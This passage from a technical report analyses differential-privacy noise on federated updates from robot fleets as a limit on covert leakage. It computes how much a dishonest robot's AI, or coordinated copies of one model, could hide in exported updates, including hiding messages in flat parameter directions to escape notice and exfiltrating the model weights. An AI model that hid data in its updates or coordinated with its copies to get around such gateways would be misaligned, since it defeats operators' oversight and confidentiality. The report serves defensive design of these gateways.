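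### Why Gboard's noise multipliers are not comparable

Google's server uses correlated noise, in which later noise partly cancels earlier noise. As a simple example, let a and b be independent random numbers with a variance of 1. The server adds a in round 1 and b − 0.5a in round 2. The model depends on the running total, which after two rounds contains noise of 0.5a + b, with a variance of 1.25. Adding independent noise of variance 1 in each round would give a variance of 2.

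The cancellation also helps an attacker. Someone who knows the other updates can use the result of round 2 to estimate *a*, so a phone that took part in round 1 can leak 25% more. The server has to raise the noise variance by 25% to make up for this, which brings the variance of the total to 1.56. That is still less than 2, so the method improves learning at the same level of protection.

Published multipliers describe the random numbers before this mixing, so putting them into 0.72/z² gives a limit that is too low. The Brazilian run with 6,500 phones had a multiplier of 8.681, which would give 0.01 bits for a phone's single participation, but the correct limit, calculated from ρ, is 0.03 bits. The error was much larger for an older method that Google used for Indonesian. Its multiplier of 7 would give 0.07 bits over five participations, while ρ gives 1.4 bits. An operator using correlated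 noise should therefore calculate the limit from ρ.

### What Gboard would need with noise on every phone

Gboard's noise multipliers and cohorts give an NSR of about 3 per round. If each of 6,500 phones added the full noise itself, the ratio would be 81 times as high. Returning it to about 3 would take 6,500² phones, or about 42 million, in every round. The largest population in these experiments was 16.6 million.

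Google can add the noise once because users trust its server. According to McMahan and colleagues, the guarantee assumes that the service provider applies the method correctly. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues write that the server combines updates immediately, without logging individual ones or giving engineers access to them.

Google has also combined server noise with secure aggregation, so that even the server can't read individual updates. Its US English model, launched in June 2023, matched the previous version's accuracy and had a ρ of 0.25, or 0.36 bits per phone. Xu and colleagues report that secure aggregation made training notably slower. The language models trained this way had around 3 million parameters, a fortieth as many as the π0.5 adapter.

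### Robot fleets today

Robot experiments involve far fewer devices than Gboard. The next table shows the most parameters a fleet could export with an NSR of 1 and z = 0.5, found by rearranging the cohort formulas.

| Robots per round | Most parameters, noise on the sum | Most parameters, per-robot noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 12 |
| 8 | 256 | 32 |
| 96 | 37,000 | 384 |
| 1,000 | 4 million | 4,000 |
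| 10,000 | 400 million | 40,000 |

The first two rows match the federated experiments by Duan and colleagues, who used up to three real sites and eight simulated ones. Their smallest export was an adapter with 40 million parameters. At z = 0.5, reaching an NSR of 1 with this adapter would take about 3,200 robots if noise is added to the sum, and 10 million if it is added to each robot's update.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* used 96 robots, a large fleet for an experiment of this kind. The robots learned five tasks, some with fewer than 96 robots, and reached success rates of 93.3% to 99.2%. Larger fleets generally did better when each robot collected data for the same length of time. If the 96 robots exported noised updates instead of recordings, they would be limited to about 37,000 parameters, even if the noise were added only to the sum of their updates.

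Duan and colleagues cite a vendor that reports shipping more than 10,000 SO-101 arms, the low-cost model in their real-world tests. With noise added to the sum of their updates, 10,000 such arms could export the full π0.5 adapter at an NSR of 0.55, but with per-robot noise they could export only 40,000 parameters. However, these arms have many owners, who would all have to take part in every round and agree on who combines the updates.

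Research on federated training for models that turn images and instructions into robot actions is also new. *Co-VLA* (2026) calls the area underexplored and names FedVLA (2025) as its first study. Duan and colleagues trained without noise.

*Modality-Decoupled Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Embodied Intelligence in 6G* (2026) tested Gaussian noise on a robot model, adding it to one part of the combined update at a time. With a noise multiplier of 4, performance fell by 1.1 percentage points when the noise was in the language part, 9.6 in the vision part and 16.0 in the part that produces actions. The harm from the same amount of noise can therefore vary greatly with which parameters a robot exports.

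The study also compared ways of dividing a strict privacy budget of ε = 0.5 among the three parts. Dividing it equally gave a success rate of 35.6%, while dividing it by how sensitive each part was to noise and how much private information it carried gave 72.7%. Without privacy protection, the rate was 84.8%. The privacy unit was a single record, so these results don't show how well the model would learn if the noise had to limit everything one robot could send.

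## Starting from a pretrained model and exporting fewer parameters

A small fleet can't send useful noised updates for billions of parameters, but a pretrained model may not need updates to that many. It starts with most of the skill, so it has less left to learn, and engineers can often express the remaining change in few parameters. Only exporting fewer parameters reduces d in the noise-to-signal ratio.

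If pretraining leaves the model a tenth as far to move, the gateway can lower the clip norm to a tenth, which shrinks the noise in proportion. The useful updates shrink just as much, so the NSR stays the same. Using a tenth of the rounds doesn't help either, because the trade-off between leakage and noise doesn't depend on the number of rounds, as the previous section showed. A better starting point still saves months of training and makes the robots useful from the first day.

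If the robots export only a tenth of the parameters, a fleet with per-robot noise needs a tenth as many robots for the same NSR and leakage limit, and a fleet with noise on the sum needs about a third as many.

### A small head on a frozen network

Rangwala and colleagues compared the two approaches with 96 sites that each clipped and noised their own update. An image network with about 500,000 parameters, trained from scratch, did no better than guessing. They then took networks pretrained by others on public data and froze them, so training no longer changed their parameters. The frozen networks turned each photograph or news article into 32 numbers, and the sites trained only a final layer, called a head, that used those numbers to choose between two categories. The head had 66 parameters, about 7,600 times fewer than the network trained from scratch.

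After ten rounds, the head classified 82.9% of the photographs correctly, compared with 97.2% without noise. For news articles, it reached 75.8%, compared with 93.8%. Rangwala and colleagues describe this as 85% and 81% of the noiseless accuracy. Guessing between two equally common categories is right half the time, so the head kept 70% of the noiseless improvement over guessing on photographs and 59% on articles.

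The noise in this test was much stronger than a limit of a few bits requires. The published privacy figures imply a noise multiplier of about 6.5 at each site, which limits leakage to 0.017 bits per update even if an outsider reads each site's update separately. At that multiplier, the NSR is 5.4 with 66 parameters and about 470 with 500,000. Accuracy was close to the level reached without noise at around ε = 10, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 0.84 and a limit of 1 bit per update. So with this few parameters, 96 sites can learn under a strict limit even if they trust nobody else to add the noise.

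However, the margin is narrow. In a version of the image test with groups of unequal size, increasing the head from 66 to 258 parameters lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 75.9%.

Rangwala and colleagues compressed the frozen network's output to 32 numbers with a method fitted to the training data. If a robot fitted this method to its own recordings and exported the result, those fitted values would leave the site without noise. The operator of a robot fleet would therefore also have to fix the compression in advance, using data from elsewhere.

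### Private fine-tuning of language models

The first strong evidence that pretraining and privacy work well together came from language models. In *Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (2024, first released in 2021), Yu, Naik and colleagues froze pretrained models and trained small adapters with clipping and noise. One of their methods, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), represents the change to a large table of parameters as the product of two thin tables. For a 1,000 × 1,000 table, a rank-16 adapter trains one 1,000 × 16 table and one 16 × 1,000 table, for a total of 32,000 parameters instead of a million. The adapter initially has no effect, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model.

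Their main test used RoBERTa-Large, a text model, on MNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With a privacy budget of ε = 6.7 and a single example as the privacy unit, the model was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 90.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. The private version trained only 0.94% as many parameters, which makes the noise vector about ten times shorter at the same noise multiplier.

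Larger models also lost less accuracy when trained privately. On the same task, RoBERTa-Base lost 4.1 percentage points and RoBERTa-Large lost 2.4. This surprised Yu and colleagues, because larger models need more noise in total and smaller ones had done better in several earlier private experiments. They suggest that noise on a small adapter moves the model only in the few directions the adapter controls, whereas noise on all the parameters pushes it in every direction and may erase what it learned in pretraining.

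Li, Tramèr and colleagues also got strong private results in 2021 while training all of a language model's parameters rather than a small adapter. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, credit them with arguing that many applications still need full fine-tuning. If noise grows with the number of parameters, it is not obvious why full fine-tuning works.

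### When extra parameters do little harm

In 2022, Li, Liu and colleagues found conditions under which the error of private learning doesn't depend on the number of parameters. They also found that when a large language model is fine-tuned privately, a few directions account for most of its gradients, the changes that training computes from the data.

A formula from Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, helps explain why this matters. They bound the average harm that noise does to the loss in one training step by

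½ × β × η² × d × s²,

where η is the step size, s is the standard deviation of the noise on each parameter and β is the sharpest curvature of the loss in any direction. The bound treats every direction as if it were that sharp. In a simple model where the curvature differs between directions, the harm is ½ × η² × s² times the sum of all the curvatures.

Suppose a model has a million parameters, and the loss curves sharply in 100 directions but only a ten-thousandth as much in each of the others. Together, the others have about as much curvature as the 100 sharp directions, so the noise does as much harm as it would in a model with 200 equally sensitive parameters. The NSR counts all million directions equally, so it overstates the problem by a factor of about 70.

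This helps an honest fleet but doesn't lower the ceiling on covert leakage, because a dishonest robot can use any direction. It could put its message in the flat directions, where it would hardly affect the model's behavior, so nobody would notice a drop in performance.

Exporting fewer parameters barely lowers the ceiling either, but it lets a small fleet learn at the same noise multiplier.

### Choosing what to export

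Zheng and colleagues restricted training further than adapters do. They trained RoBERTa-Base, which has about 125 million parameters, along only 32 to 64 directions. To find these directions, they briefly fine-tuned the whole model, recorded how its parameters moved, and extracted the directions that accounted for most of the movement. In the main training run, they computed each gradient's components along those directions, clipped them and added noise, and then converted the result into an update to the full model.

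| Method on MNLI at ε = 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All parameters | 33.5% |
| LoRA adapter | 43.3% |
| Another type of adapter | 75.7% |
| 64 directions | 86.8% |
| All parameters, no privacy | 87.8% |

The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage. All the methods used batches of 32 examples, which is very small for private training and hurts methods with many parameters the most. Yu and colleagues had reached 83.5% with the same model, at a slightly looser ε of 6.7.

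The high score also depends on finding good directions without noise. When Zheng and colleagues used part of the privacy budget to find them, accuracy fell to 35.8%, barely better than guessing among three answers. They therefore recommend taking the directions from a related public dataset. Directions from one collection of movie reviews worked fairly well for another, giving accuracies of 90.1% and 90.9%, compared with 93.2% and 93.5% when the directions came from the task itself. A robot operator could look for directions in simulations or in recordings from a site that isn't confidential.

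Sha and colleagues choose which layers of a model to train and leave the rest unchanged. They use a small part of the privacy budget to generate artificial training data, train different sets of layers on it, and keep the set that holds up best under the most harmful parameter change of about the same size as the privacy noise. With RoBERTa-Large on MNLI at ε = 5, this method reached 79.7% accuracy. Choosing layers by how well they trained without noise reached 73.7%, because some layers learn well but tolerate noise badly.

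Their results also show that training fewer parameters can lower accuracy. For OPT-350M, a small text-generating model, private LoRA averaged 58.4% over four tasks at ε = 5, while training all parameters gave 65.0% and training selected layers gave 67.3%. Accuracy was best with 15 layers and collapsed when they trained fewer than about ten. Exporting fewer parameters reduces the harm from noise, but it can leave out the change the task needs.

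The choice of parameters can carry a message. If a robot could pick any 100 of a million parameters to export, its choice could encode almost 1,500 bits, about 500 times the ceiling at z = 0.49. *SPARTA* (Makni, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses private gradients to choose which parameters to train and counts that choice as part of the privacy loss. The method needs one extra pass through the data. An operator can avoid the problem by choosing the parameters before the robots start and having the gateway reject everything else.

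### Adapters trained by 1,000 users

Most of these experiments protect single examples, but a gateway has to limit everything one robot sends. *DP-LAC* (Mehmood, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this because it treats each user's whole update as one privacy unit. It divided language tasks among 1,000 simulated users and trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter for TinyLlama, a model with about a billion parameters, over 200 rounds. The server added noise once to the sum of the users' updates.

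The model judged whether a movie review was positive with 67.7% accuracy at ε = 2, 78.1% at ε = 4 and 86.4% at ε = 8. Its accuracy at judging whether a sentence answers a question was 59.1%, 62.5% and 67.9% at the same ε values. Guessing gives about 50% on both tasks. On MNLI, where guessing gives 33%, the model reached 46.3% at ε = 4. A thousand users were therefore enough for the movie review task but not for the two harder ones.

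These budgets are much stricter than a ceiling of a few bits per update. If all 1,000 users took part in all 200 rounds, ε = 8 would require a noise multiplier of about 8.5 and limit each user to 2 bits over the entire run. A gateway that allows 3 bits per update needs a multiplier of 0.49 and lets up to 600 bits through over 200 rounds. The adapter has about 1.1 million parameters, so with 1,000 robots and noise on the sum, its NSR would be about 0.5 with a multiplier of 0.49 and about 9 with a multiplier of 8.5.

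Mehmood and colleagues also reduce the noise as training goes on. Updates usually get shorter as a model improves, so a clip norm that suits the first rounds leads to more noise than necessary in later ones. Their server tests the shared model on public data after each round and lowers the clip norm in proportion to any fall in the loss. If the loss falls by 5%, the clip norm and the noise also fall by 5%, and the covert ceiling stays the same. With the same starting clip norm, this raised accuracy on the movie reviews at ε = 4 from 63.9% to 84.4%. In the complete method, users also vote on the initial clip norm, which for a robot would be another export that needs noise.

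### Updates of a few bytes

Some models can be improved with far fewer parameters than a million-parameter adapter has. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) improved a language model with about 7.6 billion parameters by training 13 numbers. Its method, TinyLoRA, gives each layer several fixed random patterns of change. Training sets only the strength of each pattern, and many layers can share the same strengths, so there can be as few as one trained value.

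Training 13 values raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The size of the gain depends on the starting score. In another set of experiments, with different training data and settings, the same model started at 88.2% on GSM8K and rose only to 91.8%. Averaged over six math tests in those experiments, training 13 values raised the score from 40.3% to 50.1%. That is about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, which changed all 7.6 billion values and reached 55.2%.

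At 16 bits each, 13 values hold 208 bits, so a robot that exported them once without noise could leak at most 208 bits, less than two 128-bit encryption keys. But training on GSM8K took about 350 steps, and exporting the values after every step would allow about 73,000 bits. Small updates therefore still need noise if robots send many of them. With 13 parameters and z = 0.49, leakage is limited to 2.6 bits per update, and three robots that each add their own noise are enough for an NSR of about 1.

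*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) tested tiny updates on ten models. The table shows how much Qwen2.5-7B gained on MATH-500, a harder set of math problems, through ordinary training without noise. The last two columns show the NSR that a fleet of 96 robots would have with the same number of parameters at z = 0.49.

| Trained parameters | Gain in percentage points | Bits per export without noise | NSR, noise on the sum | NSR, per-robot noise |
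|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9 | 64 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 256 | 16.9 | 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| 81 million | 28.5 | 1.3 billion | 46 | 450 |

With 256 parameters, the model achieved more than half the gain from a large adapter, and 96 robots could support that export even with per-robot noise. But Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B responded much less, gaining at most 1.9 points with up to four parameters. Morris and colleagues also found that Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance.

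The number of parameters needed also depends on how the model learns. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem and a program marks the answer right or wrong. When they had the model imitate written solutions instead, training 13 parameters brought it only to 83% on GSM8K, and it needed 100 to 1,000 times as many parameters to match reinforcement learning. They attribute this to the many irrelevant details in written solutions, which the model can't distinguish from the relevant ones. A right-or-wrong signal contains at most one bit per attempt, but all of it concerns the task. Robots often learn by imitating demonstrations, as they did in the federated experiments by Duan and colleagues, so they may need larger updates than the reinforcement learning results on math suggest.

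Neither study added privacy noise. Morris and colleagues found that, for a given number of bytes, storing fewer values at 32-bit precision worked better than storing more at 16-bit precision. This may mean such small updates are sensitive to errors in each value.

### Exporting a score instead of an update

A fleet that trains only a few parameters may not need to export updates at all. Kulkarni and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with a search that needs only scores. The search tries one setting of the parameters on 256 problems, counts the correct answers, fits a statistical model to all the scores so far, and uses that model to pick the next setting. With four parameters, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 by 10.3 points, compared with 6.9 for reinforcement learning. The advantage faded from eight parameters on, and with 64 or more the search did worse than reinforcement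 learning.

Robots could use the same method in reverse. The server would send every robot the same candidate setting, the robots would try it, and each gateway would export only the share of attempts that succeeded. If every robot made 256 attempts, that share would have 257 possible values and could carry about 8 bits without noise. A success rate is never more than 50 percentage points from 50%, so the clip norm can be 50 points, and z = 0.5 then means noise with a standard deviation of 25 points. That limits each report to 1.2 bits. Averaging over 96 robots reduces the noise to 2.6 points, slightly less than the random variation in a score from 256 attempts, which can reach 3.1 points.

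The gateway would have to count the successes itself or treat the robot's count as a possible message and cover it with the noise. The robots would also spend part of their time on settings that work badly. In Kulkarni and colleagues' experiments, a bad setting led only to some wrong answers to math problems, but a robot with a bad setting might drop what it is carrying.

### New facts and rare events

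Noised fine-tuning is better at drawing out what a model learned in pretraining than at teaching it something new. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* tested this directly by fine-tuning GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, including some written after its training data ended. The researchers then had the model write articles on the new topics and measured the share of correct claims.

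| Articles | Before fine-tuning | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AI products and models | 32.9% | 31.6% | 33.8% | 37.7% |
| Science | 52.1% | 53.5% | 53.6% | 56.1% |

The model probably knew many of the science concepts from other texts, and private fine-tuning kept about a third of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the AI products did not exist when GPT-J was trained. For these, private fine-tuning kept about a fifth of the gain at ε = 16 and none at ε = 8, though the differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them. The noise did not noticeably damage what the model had learned in pretraining.

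When the privately trained models had failed to learn a fact, they spread their predictions over more alternatives and wrote false statements instead of leaving the fact out. On science topics, they often predicted the text better on average than the model trained without noise but got fewer facts right, so an operator who looks only at average performance could miss the factual errors.

A second experiment measured how often a fact has to appear for a model to learn it. The researchers invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and trained GPT-2 on them in 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With a noise multiplier of 0.5, it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total. At 0.7 and above, it learned none. Multipliers of 0.5 and 0.7 would give ceilings of 2.9 and 1.5 bits per update, so they are in the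 range a gateway would use. But a larger cohort would leave less noise in the average, so a fact might not have to appear as often.

### Benchmarks and unfamiliar sites

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini question how much the good results with public pretraining prove. Standard tests often resemble the public web data used for pretraining, while sensitive data may not. A model can then appear to learn a task privately when most of the ability came from pretraining. They also question whether training on personal information from the web counts as private just because the information is public.

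The first objection applies to several results above. Rangwala and colleagues classified everyday photographs with a network pretrained on a much larger collection of everyday photographs. Morris and colleagues mention signs that Qwen models saw problems similar to the math tests during pretraining, which might explain why 13 numbers help these models so much. The weak gains of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek fit that explanation, though differences in how the models were built could also be the cause.

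Yu and colleagues reply to the second objection that the pretrained models are already public, so using them causes no further loss of privacy. The objection matters even less for a covert channel, because a model from outside contains nothing from the isolated site. The objection about benchmarks is harder to dismiss. The GPT-J experiment avoided it by testing on articles newer than the model, and private fine-tuning helped much less in that test.

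A robot's site may differ more from public data than any of these tests did. Public robot recordings don't show a particular factory's machines, packaging or lighting, and the arms differ too. Experiments by Duan and colleagues also suggest that small exports depend on broad pretraining, because switching to an adapter hurt SmolVLA but not the more heavily pretrained π0.5.

However, much of what a robot learns at an unfamiliar site may not need to leave it. Each robot could keep a local adapter for its own calibration and surroundings behind the gateway, where it needs no noise, and export a much smaller shared adapter for skills that help elsewhere. Keeping the two separate is difficult. If the shared adapter comes to rely on corrections in the local one, it may work badly everywhere except the site where it was trained.

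## Robots that run copies of one model

The ceilings on leakage so far apply to one dishonest robot acting alone. But most fleets run the same model on every robot, so if one robot hides messages in its updates, the others may do the same. In a coordinated fleet, all the robots send copies or parts of one hidden message. When noise is added to the sum of the robots' updates, such a fleet can leak millions of times as much as one robot.

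### Messages that add up

Suppose k robots fill their updates with the same message and a trusted machine adds the updates together. Like the 64 identical contributions in the earlier batch example, the copies add up to a message kC long, while the noise on each value still has a standard deviation of zC. Putting kC in place of C in the single-robot formula gives

(d/2) × log2(1 + k²/(d × z²)) bits per round,

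which is close to 0.72 × k²/z² as long as k is well below z√d.

With per-robot noise, each copy has independent noise, and the limits for the separate updates add up. The total is at most k times the limit for one robot, however the robots divide or repeat the message. The table compares the two arrangements for the π0.5 adapter, which has 0.12 billion parameters, at z = 0.5.

| Coordinated robots | Ceiling per round, noise on the sum | Ceiling per round, per-robot noise |
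|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 bits | 2.9 bits |
| 10 | 288 bits | 29 bits |
| 100 | 29,000 bits | 288 bits |
| 1,000 | 2.8 million bits | 2,900 bits |
| 10,000 | 127 million bits | 29,000 bits |

Privacy researchers call this effect group privacy, the protection that a guarantee for one participant gives to a group. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, prove that if a procedure satisfies ρ-zCDP for one participant, it satisfies k²ρ-zCDP for any group of k. Gaussian noise reaches this limit exactly. Since ρ is 1/(2z²) here, multiplying k²ρ by 1.44 again gives 0.72 × k²/z² bits.

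A guarantee stated only as ε and δ weakens much faster. Under the general rule that Chua and colleagues cite, ε becomes kε for a group of k, and δ grows by a factor of (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, δ exceeds 1 for a group of 13, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

The problem also arises when no one is dishonest. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, give the example of Ada and her son Byron, who both join a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect both answers, so the published result contains a "double dose of information" about her. Differential privacy limits the effect of her own answer, but changing her genes could have up to twice that effect. With Gaussian noise, doubling the effect can leak up to four times as many bits.

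### Why better learning raises the fleet's ceiling

If all n robots in the cohort coordinate, k equals n. The noise-to-signal ratio with noise on the sum is z√d/n, so the formula becomes

(d/2) × log2(1 + 1/NSR²) bits per round.

At an NSR of 1, this is half a bit per exported parameter, so a fleet that exports a billion parameters could leak about 60 megabytes per round. But at z = 0.5, each robot alone could leak at most 2.9 bits.

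The ceiling now depends only on d and the NSR, since the noise multiplier and the fleet size no longer appear in it. In the simplified model from earlier, noise reduces progress per round to a share p = 1/(1 + NSR²) of what it would be without noise. Substituting p turns the ceiling into (d/2) × log2(1/(1 − p)), so for a given d, the rate of learning that a setting allows also determines how much coordinated leakage it allows.

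| NSR | Progress compared with no noise | Fleet ceiling per parameter | Fleet ceiling with a billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.007 bits | 0.9 MB |
| 2.4 | 15% | 0.12 bits | 14 MB |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 bits | 63 MB |
| 0.5 | 80% | 1.2 bits | 145 MB |
| 0.1 | 99% | 3.3 bits | 416 MB |

A larger fleet therefore doesn't solve the problem. With the π0.5 adapter and z = 0.5, about 5,500 robots reach an NSR of 1, but together they could leak 60 million bits per round. Doubling both the fleet and the noise multiplier lowers the ceiling for one robot from 2.9 bits to 0.7, but leaves the NSR at 1 and the fleet's ceiling at 60 million bits. To hold a whole fleet of n robots to the limit for one robot, the operator would have to multiply z by n, which would raise the NSR to that of a single robot and cancel the benefit of averaging.

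Bun and Steinke use the same reasoning to prove how many participants an accurate average needs. They give every participant the same random string of d bits. An accurate average reveals most of that string, so it must carry a number of bits proportional to d. Group privacy limits n participants to n²ρ nats, so n must be at least √(d/ρ), up to a constant factor. Setting ρ = 1/(2z²) gives a cohort proportional to z√d, as in the formula for an NSR of 1. Honest robots that have learned the same lesson also send a shared message, so the noise weakens their lesson as much as it weakens a shared secret.

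*How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) derives a bound on how much the sum of many users' updates reveals about one user's data. The bound falls in proportion to 1/N as the number of users N grows. Other users' updates help hide each one because users' data differ, and that variety is missing when robots all send the same message.

Per-robot noise doesn't improve the trade-off between leakage and learning either. At the same z, it gives a much lower ceiling on leakage, but only because learning gets worse too. At an NSR of 1, the fleet's ceiling is the 0.72 bits per parameter derived earlier. This is slightly higher than with noise on the sum, because the receiver sees every update separately.

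A coordinated fleet can leak a lot of data and still learn. At an NSR of 1 with a billion parameters, a hidden message with a tenth of each update's norm can carry up to 0.9 megabytes per round, while the rest of the update trains the model almost normally.

### Secrets of one robot and secrets of the whole fleet

These large ceilings apply only to information that many robots have. If only one robot knows a secret, the others can't add copies of it, and even a receiver who knew all the other robots' updates could learn at most 0.72/z² bits about the secret per round. *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (Cuff and Yu, 2016) shows that differential privacy is essentially a limit of this kind. It bounds what a result reveals about one entry to someone who already knows all the others, but it gives no such bound on the total when the entries are related.

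The limit on leakage of one robot's secret also holds over many rounds. After each round, the other robots receive the new shared model and may find traces of the secret in it. They could repeat those traces in their next updates, but the receiver has the same shared model, so it learns nothing new from the repetition.

This protection ends if the robots can share information behind the gateway. Robots at one site may be on the same local network or see the same room. If 100 of them know who visited the building, their joint ceiling at z = 0.5 is 29,000 bits per round. The operator can prevent this by clipping the site's combined update to length C, so that the site counts as one sender. But 100 sites with 100 robots each then contribute only as much signal as 100 robots, and with the π0.5 adapter the NSR rises from 0.55 to 55.

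Some secrets are the same on every robot from the start, such as the operator's standing instructions, a map installed on all the robots, and the model's own weights. The weights matter if the fleet exports only an adapter and keeps the frozen model underneath confidential. π0.5 has 57.9 billion bits of weights. A coordinated fleet sending 60 million bits per round could leak them all in about 970 rounds, or under three years of daily exports. One robot limited to 3 bits per round would need 19 billion rounds.

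A fleet can also send both kinds of secret at once. Information theorists study this as a multiple-access channel with common information. *The Capacity Region of p-Transmitter/q-Receiver Multiple-Access Channels with Common Information* (Haghi, Khosravi-Farsani and colleagues, 2011) describes each sender as having a private message and a message shared by all senders. Each robot has to fit both messages within the same clip norm. If 100 robots at z = 0.5 each split their update's squared length equally between the two messages, each robot can send about 1.4 bits of its private message, and together they can send 14,400 bits of the shared one.

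### Agreeing on a plan

To reach these ceilings, the robots must all use the same code and send the same part of the message in the same round. If each robot chose its own random direction, the messages would mostly cancel, and the squared length of their sum would grow with k instead of k².

An attacker who tampered with the model before the operator installed it could have put the plan into every copy. Without such an attacker, the copies would have to arrive at the same plan independently. They start with a lot in common, including their weights, the round number and the latest shared model, but they receive different camera images.

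*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 language models on a simpler version of this problem, in which the models had to choose the same answer from a list without communicating. They often did as well as people or better, and models from the same family agreed considerably more often. The models did worse where the obvious choice depended on culture or on common sense about numbers. More reasoning didn't help. One model often wrote long justifications and then chose the first answer in a randomly ordered list.

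Agreeing on one of a few answers is much easier than agreeing on a code for millions of parameters. A robot's AI would also need enough control over its own training to produce a specific update. These results therefore don't show that current models could come near the ceiling. But they suggest that an operator shouldn't rely on copies of one model failing to coordinate, especially since the ceiling stays the same when models improve.

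### Exporting fewer parameters

The most effective response is to reduce d, the number of exported parameters, because the fleet's leakage ceiling falls in proportion to d at a fixed NSR. With 256 parameters and an NSR of 1, the fleet can leak at most 128 bits per round, no matter how many robots it has.

The operator has to raise the noise to get the full benefit. With 96 robots, 256 parameters and z = 0.49, the NSR is 0.08 and the fleet's ceiling is about 930 bits. Raising z to 6 brings the NSR to 1 and lowers the ceiling to 128 bits for the fleet and 0.02 bits for one robot. The added noise slows learning, and the small export limits what the robots can teach one another, especially if they learn by imitation.

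### Exporting in fewer rounds

Running fewer rounds at the same NSR reduces total leakage proportionally, both for one robot and for the fleet, but the model also gets fewer updates. The operator can compensate by adding less noise in each round. This cancels the reduction in leakage for a single robot, as earlier sections showed, but not for a coordinated fleet.

Suppose 10,000 robots train the π0.5 adapter, and the useful movement should end up 10 times as long as the noise. Training over 100 rounds requires an NSR of 1 in each round, and the fleet can leak up to 6 billion bits in total. Training in a single round requires an NSR of 0.1, and the fleet can leak up to 400 million bits, 15 times less. One robot can leak up to about 86 bits in total either way. The fleet's limit is lower with a single round because its signal is strong enough for the logarithm to flatten, so reducing the noise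 in a round adds few extra bits. A lone robot's signal is far too weak for the logarithm to flatten, so its limit stays about the same.

Whether one round is enough depends on the model. *Revisiting Federated Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) compared one round with three when ten simulated participants fine-tuned pretrained language models, with the same total local training and no noise. With an adapter, Llama-13b correctly answered 58.1% of a set of difficult science questions after one round and 55.7% after three. When the participants trained all the parameters on the same data, accuracy was lower after one round (45.1%) than after three (47.6%). The paper also cites an experiment in which a small image classifier trained in one round was about 20 percentage points less accurate than one trained in five.

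Wang and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning changes a large pretrained model only slightly, so participants' updates can still be combined after long separate training. In one of their tests, however, models that each participant trained alone did almost as well as the combined model. Sharing added little there, so the result is weaker evidence about robots that need to learn from one another's sites.

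### Using different models

An operator could divide the fleet among m different models, hoping that each group would have its own secrets and its own plan. For m independent groups of equal size, Bun and Steinke's bound limits the leak to 1/m of the limit for one coordinated fleet, so ten groups could leak at most about a tenth as much. The limit for one robot doesn't change.

Learning suffers greatly when robots have different models, because a parameter in one model has no counterpart in another and the robots can't simply average their updates. If each of ten groups averages only its own updates, the NSR for every model is ten times as high. *PracMHBench* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that avoid this split. Some give each device a smaller piece of one large model, but these pieces are hardly independent because they come from the same network. Others use distillation,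 in which the server runs the different models on public data, combines their outputs and has every device train on the result. FedProto, one of the two methods for entirely different designs, was among the two worst performers on every task when devices had limited computing power.

Different models may not stay independent either. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave a language model a preference for a certain animal, had it write lists of numbers, and trained other models on those numbers. When both models were copies of the same original, 97% of the trained models came to favor the animal more than any model in a comparison group did, and their preference typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the models came from two different families, this happened in 14% of runs, and the preference typically rose by 2.5 points. The experiment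 used the kind of training that distillation relies on. A passed-on preference is still far from a shared code, so mixing models probably makes spontaneous coordination harder, but it does little against an attacker who can tamper with all of them.

### Drawing smaller random cohorts

The operator can also have only a random part of the fleet contribute in each round. If all 10,000 robots export the π0.5 adapter at z = 0.5, the fleet can leak at most 127 million bits per round. If a random 1,000 export it instead, the limit falls to 2.8 million. But the noise-to-signal ratio rises from 0.55 to 5.5, which cuts progress per round from 77% of the noise-free rate to 3%.

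Random cohorts help more when only some of the robots are dishonest. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) points out that if each member of a group of k takes part with probability q, the group's influence in a round depends on the random number who take part, which averages kq. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (2024) shows how to calculate the exact privacy budget of such a group. For 100 coordinated robots that each have a 10% chance of taking part, the ceiling at z = 0.5 falls from 29,000 bits per round to about 310. The gateways or a trusted combining machine must select the cohort, since dishonest robots would otherwise always take part.

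This gain also disappears if the operator reduces the noise to restore learning. A cohort a tenth as large needs a tenth of the noise multiplier to keep the same NSR. The 100 robots could then leak about 31,000 bits per round, slightly more than when all the robots took part, and a single robot could leak 288 bits each time the draw included it.

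## Choosing and testing a setting

Suppose an operator has 1,000 robots and allows each one to leak at most 3 bits per round over 100 rounds, or 300 bits in total. This sets the noise multiplier at z = 0.49. The operator still has to decide how many parameters to export and where to add the noise.

### Options for 1,000 robots

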